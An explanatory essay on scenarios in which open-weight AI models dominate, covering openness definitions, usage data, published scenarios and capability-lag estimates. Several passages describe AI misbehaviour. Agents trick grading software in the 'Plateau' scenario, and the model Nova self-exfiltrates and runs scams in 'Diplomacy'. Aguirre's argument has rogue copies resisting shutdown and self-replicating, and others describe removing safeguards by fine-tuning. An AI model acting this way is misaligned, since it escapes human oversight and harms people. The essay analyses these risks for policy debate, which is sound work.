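# Futures in which open AI models dominate, and how a community might choose among them

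## What it means for open models to dominate

An open AI model is one that anyone can download and run on a computer of their choosing. A closed model stays with its developer or a licensed host, and people can use it only by sending requests over the internet, as they do with the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The most capable models have mostly been closed, but open models have stayed close enough behind, and spread widely enough, that a world in which they become the main form of AI is worth considering. In such a world, anyone might be able to run the most capable system, or open models might handle most everyday work while a handful of companies keep something stronger to themselves.

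### How developers make and run a model

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which pass data through many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, set by a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as the repeated adjustment of these weights. The network produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to make the next output slightly better. After billions or trillions of examples, the weights hold what the model has learned. The model consists of these weights and a program that lays out the layers and runs them, so people can use it without the training data.

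Training has two main stages. Pre-training gives the model a broad base of information and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training then shapes the model for use. Much of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as radiology images or conversations in which the right answer is a refusal. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power than pre-training, so although few organisations can make a leading model, many people can change one once its weights are published. A clinic can adapt the model to write medical notes, and somebody else can use the same method to train away its refusals.

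Distillation is a cheaper way to pass ability from one model to another. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The developer needs only those outputs, so the teacher can be a closed model, even if its owner's terms of service forbid it.

Running a finished model, called inference, uses computing power every time. For this reason, *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), a paper that argues for publicly funded AI, calls weights "inert" on their own. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (a near-synonym for weights) and is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to the programmer Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. That is about a hundred times what a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes a design that activates only 16 of 896 "expert" sub-networks at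 a time, which saves calculation, but the machine still needs room for the whole file. Most people who use K3 will therefore use it on somebody else's hardware, though open weights let them choose whose. On the day the weights came out, seven providers already offered the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models.

### Open-weight, open-source and closed

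Bengio and colleagues place AI models on a scale from secret to fully public. At the closed end, outsiders cannot use the model at all. Further along, they can use it through an app (the image generator Midjourney), send it requests from their own software (Claude 4), or fine-tune it through the developer's service without holding the weights (GPT-5). All of these models are closed. A model is open-weight when anyone may download its weights, as with Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. Developers of still more open models also publish the training data and code, some with limits on use and, at the open end of the scale, without any.

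Only that far end matches what programmers have long meant by open source. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It says anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make this possible, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

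The dispute began over whether a description of the training data can stand in for the data itself. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* divides training data by what the law permits. Developers must share whatever they legally can. For data that is public, or that others can obtain for a fee, they must say where to get it. They must describe data they cannot share, such as patient records, in enough detail that a hospital could assemble an equivalent set. The Initiative argues that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to the few fields where all the data can be freely shared, while closed developers continued to train on everything else.

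In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, Kühn (2024) objected on behalf of many software-freedom advocates that the public cannot reproduce the process that built a model without its training sets. He also complained that the Initiative had fitted its definition to existing systems. He said he did not know whether fully public training data was the only acceptable answer, and he wanted the document published as recommendations while people worked out the question. According to FOSS Force (2025), Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, two prominent figures in open-source software, still rejected the definition a year later.

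Both sides have a point, because they have different activities in mind. A person can change a model by fine-tuning its weights without seeing the training data, but is much worse off without that data when trying to understand why the model behaves as it does. Tan and colleagues argue that researchers who lack the data and the post-training methods cannot verify a developer's safety claims and can only observe the model's outputs.

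In practice, most prominent models fall short of even the looser standard. When volunteers tested models against the definition, Pythia, OLMo, T5 and two others passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* that fully open projects typically get less attention and use than the large corporate models. Kimi K3 would also fail. Its licence requires any company that sells access to models, and whose group revenue exceeds 20 million dollars over twelve months, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Willison credits Moonshot with calling the model only "open weight", but the Beijing municipal government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) uses the less accurate label "open-source". Critics use the term "open-washing" when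 developers market a model as open but withhold the parts outsiders would need to scrutinise or rebuild it. If open models came to dominate on present terms, people could run and alter the world's main AI systems but could not rebuild them or see what went into them.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and then no other open-weight language model for six years. Meta's Llama models filled that gap from 2023. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on a number of tests, and in August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but did not release the weights until 27 July. During those eleven days, as Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) pointed out, no outside developer could inspect, modify or run the model.

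### Four senses of "dominate"

Open models could dominate by handling most AI work, bringing in most of the revenue, being the most capable, or being the base on which other people build. These kinds of dominance coincide less often than one might expect.

Open models could become the usual way people use AI and still earn only a small share of the revenue. MIT Sloan reports a study by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, who followed traffic on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models accounted for close to 80% of the tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and nearly 96% of the revenue. In the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, Nagle writes that closed models cost about six times as much on average, which is enough to explain the difference between those two shares. If an open token costs 1 and a closed one costs 6, then 80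 closed tokens bring in 480 and 20 open ones bring in 20, so closed models take 96% of the revenue. At that price gap, open models would need about 86% of all use to take half the revenue.

OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the world's spending on inference, and its customers like to switch between models, so the percentages themselves do not carry over to the whole market. They also exclude anyone who runs a downloaded model privately, since that person pays no provider.

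How capable an open model looks depends heavily on the test. Moonshot concedes that its open model, Kimi K3, trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 comes close to those two on popular benchmarks but is far behind the frontier in mathematics and, according to an independent British test, in cyber operations. Someone worried about cyberattacks and someone who wants a cheap coding assistant could therefore look at K3 and reach opposite conclusions about whether open models have caught up.

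Open models are almost bound to lead as a base for other people's work, because a developer can take one, fine-tune it, compress it to fit a smaller machine and publish the result under a new name. The nearest equivalents with a closed model are fine-tuning on the owner's terms and distillation. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* links the rapid growth in the number of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, to developers who adapt existing models to niche uses. Smith and colleagues describe a growing set of organisations that specialise in such repackaging. A product takes on properties of the model it is built on, though its users may never learn which model that is. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers who build on an open model inherit its vulnerabilities. They can also inherit its values. Smith and colleagues cite users' finding that DeepSeek's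 model would not discuss Tiananmen Square.

Which sense of dominance matters depends on the concern. Capability matters most for dangerous misuse, revenue for the survival of the companies that train models, and how widely a model is used for the spread of flaws, since a flaw spreads furthest through a model that thousands of products share.

### A release is permanent

Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Open models are also harder to fix. The owner of a closed model can correct a fault for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open model can only publish a corrected version and hope that people adopt it.

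A company cannot close a model again once it has opened it. When nobody is sure how dangerous a model is, this favours waiting, because the company can still open the model later.

How strongly it favours waiting is less clear. Delay holds back researchers and poorer regions that could not otherwise afford a strong model. It also achieves little if a rival has already released something just as good, and Smith and colleagues cite work suggesting that many harms come from capable AI being widely available, whether open or closed. These concerns lead to the idea of marginal risk, the risk that an open release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models and other tools. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of small increases can compound. If each of ten releases raised the total risk by 5% over the one before, each might look acceptable, yet the total risk would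 end up 63% higher. A closed model may not stay closed either, since thieves could steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025.

People can still restrict the supply of new open models. Tan and colleagues note that companies like Meta can stop releasing models, or tighten their licences, whenever they like. A licence can also bind a large hosting company, which has an address and a bank account, long after anonymous downloaders have stopped heeding it. A group that wanted to leave an open future could therefore change course on the next model. Earlier models would remain available to anyone who had kept a copy, though they would slowly fall behind.

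### Who the community is

No single body chooses among these futures. "Community" can mean several groups, and each of them has a hand on something different.

| Group | What it can decide | What it cannot decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of models | Whether to release, when, which parts, and under what licence | What other people do with the copies |
| Users, and firms that build on models | Which models to run, on whose machines, and whether to share data and improvements | Whether the next strong model will be open |
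| Safety researchers | What to test, which safeguards to work on, and which findings to publish | Whether a developer acts on the findings |
| A country | Rules and exemptions for open releases, and public money for models and computing power | What developers release abroad |
| An international group | Shared evidence, common standards, pooled computing power | Whether a reluctant member complies |

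These powers are very unequal. Smith and colleagues argue that a few large technology companies hold much of the authority to define "open" and decide what gets released. Some institutions outside industry also have such influence, including the Open Source Initiative, which developed its definition by consulting volunteers.

A mid-sized country can choose to have its own open model, but it probably needs partners to have a frontier model, meaning one among the most capable of its time. Tan and colleagues describe how European teams used public computing grants to train separate models for separate languages. The models worked in those languages, but the effort split public resources so finely that no team had enough computing power for a frontier model. Europe has since moved towards broadly multilingual models.

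### Scenario, forecast and backcasting

Writing about the future of open AI includes both forecasts and scenarios, which readers often confuse. A forecast attaches a probability or a date to an event, such as a 40% chance that open models handle most AI use by 2030. Forecasters can be scored once the outcomes are known. A scenario is a consistent account of how a future could come about, and it need not be the most likely one. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. Adding steps to a scenario makes it less likely, though a detailed scenario tends to feel probable because each step follows naturally from the one before. If a scenario needs five independent steps and each has an 80% chance, the whole scenario has a chance of about 33%.

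Backcasting starts with a future that people want and works back to the steps that would lead there. Participants in Smith and colleagues' workshop took a similar approach, describing desirable futures and then turning their aspirations into actions. A backcast fails if it contains a step that nobody is able or willing to take, so it depends on knowing who can decide what.

Six scenarios cover most of the possibilities. In an open frontier, the most capable models in the world are open. In an open majority behind a closed frontier, open models do most of the work, but closed models remain more capable. In publicly provided open AI, public institutions pay for the models and are accountable for them. In defensive decentralised development, many independent groups build AI and prioritise protective technology. In unmanaged spread, open models go everywhere and nobody manages the process. In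 the sixth scenario, an open period ends because developers stop releasing their best models or governments make them stop. One scenario can lead to another. For example, a serious accident during unmanaged spread might persuade governments to end the open period.

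## Written scenarios of a world of open models

The best-known stories about the near future of AI barely mention open models. In *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a leading American company uses AI to speed up its own research until it has superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person). The plot follows that company, a Chinese rival and their governments. Andrew Dickson (2025), in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” …*, found the term "open source" in it only once, in an aside about activists, and not at all in a similar story, *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. Leopold Aschenbrenner discussed open models in *Situational Awareness* but expected them to fall far behind because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their methods.

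Dickson does not oppose open-source AI, and he does not want governments to regulate it yet. He points out that open models already existed, that companies such as Meta seemed committed to releasing more, and that the research organisation Epoch AI estimated at the time that the best open models were only about a year behind the best closed ones. He thinks an author who leaves open models out of a scenario should therefore explain what happened to them.

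He also thinks the omission hides dangers. Open models are harder to make safe after release, and the people running them may include the governments of North Korea or Iran, or somebody who sets an AI loose on purpose. He argues that a slowdown at the frontier could make matters worse, because the world would wait longer for a superintelligence that could police the weaker models. That argument works only if open developers keep advancing while the leaders pause, which they can't do for long if they mostly copy the leaders.

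### Does a year's delay matter?

Kokotajlo replied in the comments under Dickson's post that, through the end of 2027, open models would not be good enough to make a devastating virus on their own, and that few groups wanted one anyway. He would worry much more if somebody could show him, for example, ten groups that wanted to build such a virus and lacked only the knowledge a language model could supply. He dismissed Dickson's fear of drone assassinations because a drone needs a pilot or a tiny image-recognition model, and a large language model adds nothing.

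He gave a different answer for the years after 2027, writing that once AI is rapidly improving AI, a one-year lag is so long "that it means irrelevance". Dickson replied with an example from *AI 2027*, in which a closed model offers plans in February 2028 for mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, which could destroy the biosphere. With a one-year lag, anyone could download a model with the same ability by February 2029, and Dickson asked why that would not deserve a mention when the closed model had terrified its makers a year earlier.

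Kokotajlo explained that, by then, an army of superintelligences would be working in the economy and the military. They would probably catch terrorists who tried to use the open model, and if mirror life escaped, they would know how to stop it or limit the damage. He also doubted that anyone would necessarily release such a model. He said twice that he was not confident in any of this, and that the scenario left it out for lack of space. He added that in the version where the race continues, the leaders would realistically launch first strikes on any rival that looked like a real threat. He invited Dickson to write a three-page alternative.

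They disagree partly because they measure different things. Suppose the length of task that the best model can handle doubles every four months. A model one year behind can handle tasks an eighth as long. If the doubling time falls to one month, a model one year behind can handle tasks only about one four-thousandth as long. Kokotajlo is right that fast progress makes open models look weak beside the frontier. But the knowledge needed to build a pathogen stays the same as the frontier advances, so an open model one year behind becomes that dangerous a year after the closed one did, however far ahead the closed one is by then.

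The lag only delays that kind of harm, so its value depends on how defenders use the time. Kokotajlo assumes that they will spend the year using superintelligence for surveillance and biodefence. That requires very fast progress and an AI that obeys the people who deploy it. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the AI does not obey, a much worse outcome in which open models are also irrelevant. If progress is slower, defenders will not have superintelligence to use during that year, and Dickson's worry stands. Kokotajlo agreed that the answer depends on how fast AI takes off.

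The lag might also shrink. Another person in the same discussion pointed out that "reasoning", training a model to work through a problem in steps, had spread within months of its invention. One team spent about 4,500 dollars fine-tuning a small open model and made it competitive with frontier models at high-school mathematics, though at nothing else. Governments could in principle find and stop a training run that costs billions, since it needs a huge building full of chips, but they have little hope of finding one that costs a few thousand dollars. The commenter also believed that large-scale training was yielding smaller and smaller gains. Later models have not borne that out, but cheap copying does not depend on it.

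### A plateau with two endings

Open models have a much larger part in *The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations. It contains five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether AI research speeds itself up or levels off, and in whether one actor or many lead it.

Open models spread furthest in *Plateau*. Developers run out of good training text, and AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering the work. Investors lose patience. Distillation lets developers fit most of a leading model's ability into a model that runs on a phone. Some companies publish their older and smaller models, and communities fine-tune these for their own languages and interests. In early 2027 the fictional leading company, FrontierAI, bets on one last training run with five times the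 computing power of any earlier public model.

If the run disappoints, the story ends in the Centre's "A bright winter" scenario. AI shares crash, but open models keep prices low and people have time to adapt. Cybercrime rises, though large firms and essential services have good defences. Nobody makes a novel bioweapon, partly because AI still cannot predict how particular mutations change a virus and partly because suppliers of biological materials have tightened their checks. By 2029 AI is an ordinary tool available to almost everyone.

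If the run succeeds, "Decentralised mayhem" follows. Four months later OmniAI, an American company known for releasing its weights, has an equally good model. It worries about misuse, so it withholds the software that turns the model into a reliable agent and adjusts the weights to resist harmful fine-tuning. Volunteers soon write the missing software. In December 2027 a research collective defeats the fine-tuning protection without degrading the model, and uncensored copies circulate. OmniAI urges everybody to upgrade their security, but few do. Ransomware then cripples shops, delivery networks and town governments. In 2028 the United States, the European Union and China ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (basic calculations). Small firms end up having to pay closed providers for protection.

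That threshold is low. FrontierAI's run in the scenario used more than fifty times as much computation, so the ban would forbid the open release of many models that were already ordinary and had hurt nobody. Governments in the scenario legislate hastily, so such a broad rule is unsurprising.

Both endings have the same open ecosystem, but they differ in whether open developers make a sudden gain in ability before ordinary organisations have prepared for it. "A bright winter" is calm largely because the best models have stopped improving, and on the Centre's timetable progress should have been flattening by late 2026. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) instead reports continued progress, with the best models completing software tasks of about twelve hours roughly half the time. The plateau that "A bright winter" depends on has therefore not happened, at least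 for now, whereas "Decentralised mayhem" requires only a capable open model and a public that ignores warnings.

### Defence first, or tools without agency

One way to avoid the mayhem is to prepare defences before the models arrive. D/acc (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration) aims to do this by speeding up technology that protects people ahead of technology that helps attackers or concentrates power. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote a d/acc scenario for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, after interviewing people such as Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In it, many independent groups make progress in science, government and infrastructure, using technologies that let them coordinate without a central authority.

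Open models fit easily into such a world because a small group can adapt one without asking a company for permission. They also don't need to match frontier models, provided protective tools reach clinics and town halls about as quickly as new abilities reach criminals. The difficulty is getting these institutions to act. In "Decentralised mayhem", the warnings were public but ignored. Someone has to pay for defences before any damage occurs, and decentralisation can make it less clear who that is.

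Petrini and Erkers paired this with a Tool AI scenario, in which developers build powerful systems that assist people but have little ability to act on their own. The Foresight Institute presents it as a way to get many of the benefits associated with artificial general intelligence (AGI) without building AGI. A Future of Life Institute Podcast episode with Erkers discusses how the two pathways might be combined. An open tool would be an obvious way to do this, but users could turn it into an agent. In the Centre's story, OmniAI withheld the software that made its model an agent, and other people wrote their own. A company can refuse to turn a tool it hosts into an agent, but once it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can make that choice.

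### The argument that open AGI cannot be contained

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, contributed to the Tool AI scenario and has made the strongest case against releasing anything more autonomous. By AGI, Aguirre (2025), in *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity*, means an AI that can match human experts across a wide range of tasks while working entirely unsupervised. His argument runs in steps:

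1. A developer releases an AGI, or a thief steals it, or it copies itself out. Because it is useful and easy to copy, it spreads.
2. Somebody removes its guardrails with cheap fine-tuning, as users did soon after each release of Meta's Llama models.
3. Some of the unguarded copies pursue goals of their own or of reckless owners. For nearly any goal it helps to have money, computers and protection from being switched off, and an AGI is able to obtain them.
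4. The copies multiply and improve themselves faster than people can respond. Aguirre compares them to an invasive species, such as the cane toad, arriving somewhere with no natural predators.
5. People gradually hand over jobs, then management, then government, until no human institution can reverse course.

Aguirre concludes that nobody should develop AGI until they can definitely keep it under control. His argument also applies to closed developers, since their models can leak.

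The second step is the best supported. The conclusion depends mostly on the fourth and fifth, and Aguirre's evidence is too weak to justify calling the outcome "virtually inevitable". An invasive species thrives because nothing in its new home can fight it, but people facing a rogue AGI would have AGIs of their own. Aguirre answers that America and its allies already have excellent virologists and physicists, so giving everyone expert help mostly benefits those countries' enemies. This is a fair point about secret weapons knowledge, but it is less convincing about cybersecurity, where defenders are short of labour and would gain a great deal from cheap experts.

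Computing power is another difficulty for the fourth step, because a large model needs a lot of expensive hardware. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger on AI, says he objected to OpenAI's early plan to be open because he assumed anyone with the model could become a frontier laboratory. He now thinks people who download the weights can use the model but cannot improve it. The 4,500-dollar fine-tune shows that they can make some improvements, but he is right that they cannot carry out the enormous training runs behind the leading models. A runaway AGI would have to rent or steal its hardware from companies that can switch it off.

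The Centre for Future Generations imagines such a case in its scenario *Diplomacy*. A closed model called Nova copies itself onto rented servers and collects about $140,000, mainly through scams and cryptocurrency theft. Once outside researchers notice, its maker, the American military and the cloud companies shut it down. They could not have shut it down if thousands of people had been running Nova on their own machines. Whether Aguirre is right depends a good deal on how much hardware an AGI needs, which could change as developers make models more efficient.

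### How an open period ends

Alexander expects governments to ban open-weight AI after the first disaster. He wrote in August 2026, a month after Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed a letter supporting open weights. He is neutral on open weights himself, though he thinks they are the only way a person can truly own an AI, and that people without them could become "corporate serfs". But the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and he thinks criminals will use them to do billions of dollars of damage. He predicts that everyone will then panic and the government will act long before the internet collapses.

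He makes the same argument about bioterrorism. On Wikipedia's list of such attacks by people outside government, the median number of deaths is zero. AI will make these attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax letter would be enough to trigger the ban.

The main weakness, which Alexander acknowledges, is that there may be no small attack between the doubling and the thousandfold increase, because bioterrorism is rare and AI is moving fast. The thousandfold increase takes about nine further doublings. Suppose, for illustration, that attempts come at random about once a year. If effectiveness doubles every four months, those nine doublings take three years, and there is a 95% chance of at least one attempt that could serve as a warning. If it doubles every month, they take nine months, and the chance falls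 to about 53%. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that the hacking alone should be warning enough.

His forecast has another gap, because a ban cannot recall the models that people already have. Waiting for a small disaster is safe only if none of those models can cause a large one. Alexander draws some comfort from the closed companies' lead, which he puts at about six months. If their AI is aligned with human wishes, it can warn people and help them prepare, but as with Kokotajlo's year, the lead helps only if people use it.

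Openness can also end without any disaster involving an open model. In *Big AI*, another scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, investors tell OmniAI that it could be making more money. After a disappointing release, the company opens only its smaller, older models. When somebody later uses open models to make deepfakes of the President, executives of the major laboratories, including OmniAI, urge the White House to restrict open releases of powerful models. In *Diplomacy*, the Nova affair, which involved a closed model, frightens the public. The American and Chinese governments nevertheless agree to ban open models trained with more than 10^27 operations, as part of a deal that also keeps more capable closed models from the public. In *Arms race*, China discovers a secret American project, merges its AI companies into a national consortium and has them stop publishing weights.

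In both endings of *Big AI*, the United States restricts open models above 10^26 operations. In one, Europe has nearly finished its own large computing centre and requires developers to open any publicly funded model. Its open agents are slightly inferior to the American ones, but people can switch to them. In the other, the United States also forbids cloud companies to host large training runs for open models, even abroad. Europe has no alternative, and the American companies can threaten to leave. A country that fears losing open models would do well to have its own computing power before a ban.

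### What governments have written

British officials have twice published a scenario built around open models. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2023) includes the earlier one, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", in which somebody releases highly capable but erratic open-source models, and misuse and accidents do serious harm. The benefits are large if people can limit the harm.

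The office published a new set of scenarios in June 2026, including one called "Open Frontier". In it, conflict in East Asia disrupts chip supplies, and AI progress slows after 2028. Businesses that cannot get enough computing power turn to cheaper open models, which are good enough for most purposes. Shares in the leading closed companies fall, which sets off a wider correction. By 2030 American, European and Chinese developers all compete near the frontier. Prices are low, start-ups flourish, and medium-sized countries depend less on the United States.

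Many of them depend on China instead. Chinese models are the default outside the United States and Europe, and Western regulators have little power over them. Open models are easier for outsiders to examine, but their safeguards are also easy to remove, and attackers are generally ahead of defenders. AI can run hacking campaigns that last for weeks. Occasionally an operator loses control of a system, which gathers resources and evades attempts to shut it down. Rather than this scenario, the Government Office for Science expects a few large companies to keep dominating the frontier to 2030, while abilities behind the frontier become cheap and common.

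Alexander finds it implausible that a government would fail to act after repeated disasters, yet in "Open Frontier" the harm is serious and openness survives. This is partly because the office left out any action by the British government so that officials could test policies against the story. But the two also disagree on substance. Alexander has in mind an American ban. If the most popular open models come from a country that does not join it, a ban at home may stop local companies and change little else.

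In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios that differ in the speed of AI progress, not in whether models are open. They found too little evidence to rule out any of them. The OECD covers open models separately in *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*.

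Written scenarios tend to pair slow AI progress with strong open models and fast progress with weak ones. Open models flourish in *Plateau* and "Open Frontier" and fade in *AI 2027*. In "Take-Off", the British scenario with the fastest progress, the notable developers stop releasing weights altogether. The pairing is plausible, since other developers can catch up when the leaders slow down, but it doesn't always hold. Kimi K3 came close to the leading closed models on popular benchmarks in 2026, when the leaders were progressing quickly.

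### Five variables and six futures

These stories differ mainly in how far open models trail, who supplies them, how well their safeguards hold, how strong society's defences are, and whether openness lasts.

The capability lag ranges from almost nothing in "Open Frontier" to 18 months in another British scenario, "Transformation Economy". Even with the 18-month lag, the Government Office for Science describes open models as giving attackers significant help, because the frontier is so advanced that models well behind it are still dangerous. The risk depends on how capable open models are and how long defenders have had to prepare for that level of capability.

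Who supplies open models matters mainly because it determines who can cut off the supply. In *Big AI*, American investors and lawmakers can do so, and in *Arms race*, the Chinese government can. In "Open Frontier", suppliers are spread over several countries, so no single government can cut off the supply.

The authors nearly agree on safeguards, and Dickson, Aguirre and Alexander all expect users to strip them from open models. The most hopeful case in any of the stories is OmniAI's special protection, which lasts a few months. Because safeguards are so weak in every story, whether the outcome is good or bad depends most on society's defences. These defences also affect the last variable, because an open period is more likely to survive if open models have not yet done spectacular damage.

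Different settings of the five variables give the six futures below. None of the authors uses this grouping, and the futures can overlap or follow one another.

| Future | Capability lag | Main suppliers | Safeguards | Society's defences | Does openness last? | Who favours or fears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open frontier | Little or none | Leading companies in several countries | Users can remove them | Must face the strongest models at once | While the leaders keep publishing | Meta and DeepSeek have declared it their aim; Aguirre fears it if the frontier is AGI |
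| Open majority behind a closed frontier | Months to well over a year | Companies releasing cheaper or older models | Users can remove them | Have a head start, if people use it | While releases pay and no disaster intervenes | Alexander would let it run; Dickson fears its neglected dangers |
| Publicly provided open AI | Depends on public spending | Public institutions | Outsiders can check them; users can still remove them | Depend on the same institutions | While voters keep paying | Tan and colleagues favour it |
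| Defensive decentralised development | Matters less | Many independent groups | Not the main protection | Strong and widespread | Yes, if defence stays ahead | The Foresight Institute explores it without endorsing it |
| Unmanaged spread | Short, or shrinking | Anyone able to train or adapt a model | Fail quickly | Weak | Until a disaster, or indefinitely | Dickson and Aguirre fear it; none of these authors favours it |
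| An open period that ends | Grows after the closure | Closed companies, with old open copies in circulation | Hold better on new models | Bought from closed companies, or built by the state | No | Alexander expects it; Aguirre opposes any release of AGI |

The British scenario "Open Frontier" shows how these futures overlap. Open and closed models are about equally capable, which gives the scenario its name. But closed systems still do the most advanced research, as in an open majority behind a closed frontier, and there are crime and rogue agents, as in unmanaged spread. "Decentralised mayhem" moves from unmanaged spread to the end of an open period in well under a year.

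People who favour one future may get another. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in early 2024 that his company would build AGI and open-source it. He presumably did not want it to spread unmanaged, but a developer who publishes the strongest model cannot control how well everyone else has prepared. Writers who fear open AI run a similar risk. If a ban leaves only two companies with good models, their customers may end up in the same position as the Europeans in the unhappier ending of *Big AI*.

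### What a scenario can prove

A scenario can show that an outcome is possible in principle, provided each step could follow from the one before. It can also reveal a missing step, which a critic can spot without knowing the future. Dickson asked what had happened to the open models in *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo had to supply a mechanism that was not in the story.

A scenario cannot show that one thing causes another, because the author chose both. Two of the British scenarios give AI the lowest capability score, one out of five. "Slow Burn" has moderately wide access to models and scores four for security, while "Open Frontier" has the widest access and scores two. The difference in security does not measure the effect of openness, because the Government Office for Science assigned the scores before writing up the stories, and the two worlds also differ in how widely people use AI and how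 well countries cooperate. In the 2023 round, which supplied the method, five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. Officials discarded the incoherent ones, and experts voted for the five of the remaining 13 that they found most diverse and informative. Because the experts chose for variety, the number of scenarios that end badly does not indicate how likely a bad ending is.

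For the same reason, the many scenarios in which governments ban open models after a scare are weak evidence that governments would do so. The writers may have noticed something true about politics, or they may find a crisis a convenient way to end a story. Neither the British office nor Hobbs and colleagues give probabilities for their scenarios, and the Centre for Future Generations says that even where it places its scenarios on its two axes is approximate.

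Evidence for a scenario has to come from outside the story. The Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes one way to get it. The institute worked with the forecasting site Metaculus to turn milestones from its pathways into questions that people answer with a probability and that events will eventually settle. A similar list for open models would include how far they now lag behind closed ones, whether anyone has made a safeguard that survives fine-tuning, and how quickly ordinary organisations install the defences they are offered.

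## How widely open models are used and how far they trail

Estimates of how far open models trail the best closed ones range from three months to most of a year, depending on who measures and how. Epoch AI, the research organisation that Dickson relied on, put the average lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. Both figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into a single score.

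### What counts as catching up

Epoch calculates how far open models lag on each day and publishes the average over all the days. For each day, it takes the open model with the highest score so far and finds the last date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better. The lag is the time since that date.

The result depends a good deal on what "clearly better" means. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. Under its lenient rule, an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under a stricter rule that required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag for 2026 would be six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores 151.6, and Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November. By the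 strict rule, K2.6 was at least five months behind when it came out. By the lenient rule, it could tie with newer models, because its uncertainty range is 148 to 159.

Epoch also reports the gap in points, which averaged 8 in 2026 (90% confidence interval 7 to 11) and about 7 in the earlier estimate. It compares 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so a four-month lag can correspond to a difference that took OpenAI twice as long to produce. The rise in the lag from three months to four is too small to show that open models are falling behind, because the choice of rule alone moves the figure by two months.

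Epoch gives two reasons why its estimate may be too low. Closed companies don't always release their strongest models, and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two sets of benchmarks and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may be an artefact of hosting, because people who run private tests often send their questions to an outside host to keep them secret from the developer, and the host may run an open model badly.

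### Longer lags on particular tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in this ability. The lag had been six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of models released from January to September 2025.

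The lower end comes from 70 short tasks, ranging in difficulty from those suited to a technically minded novice to those suited to someone with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as two closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older. The upper end comes from "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

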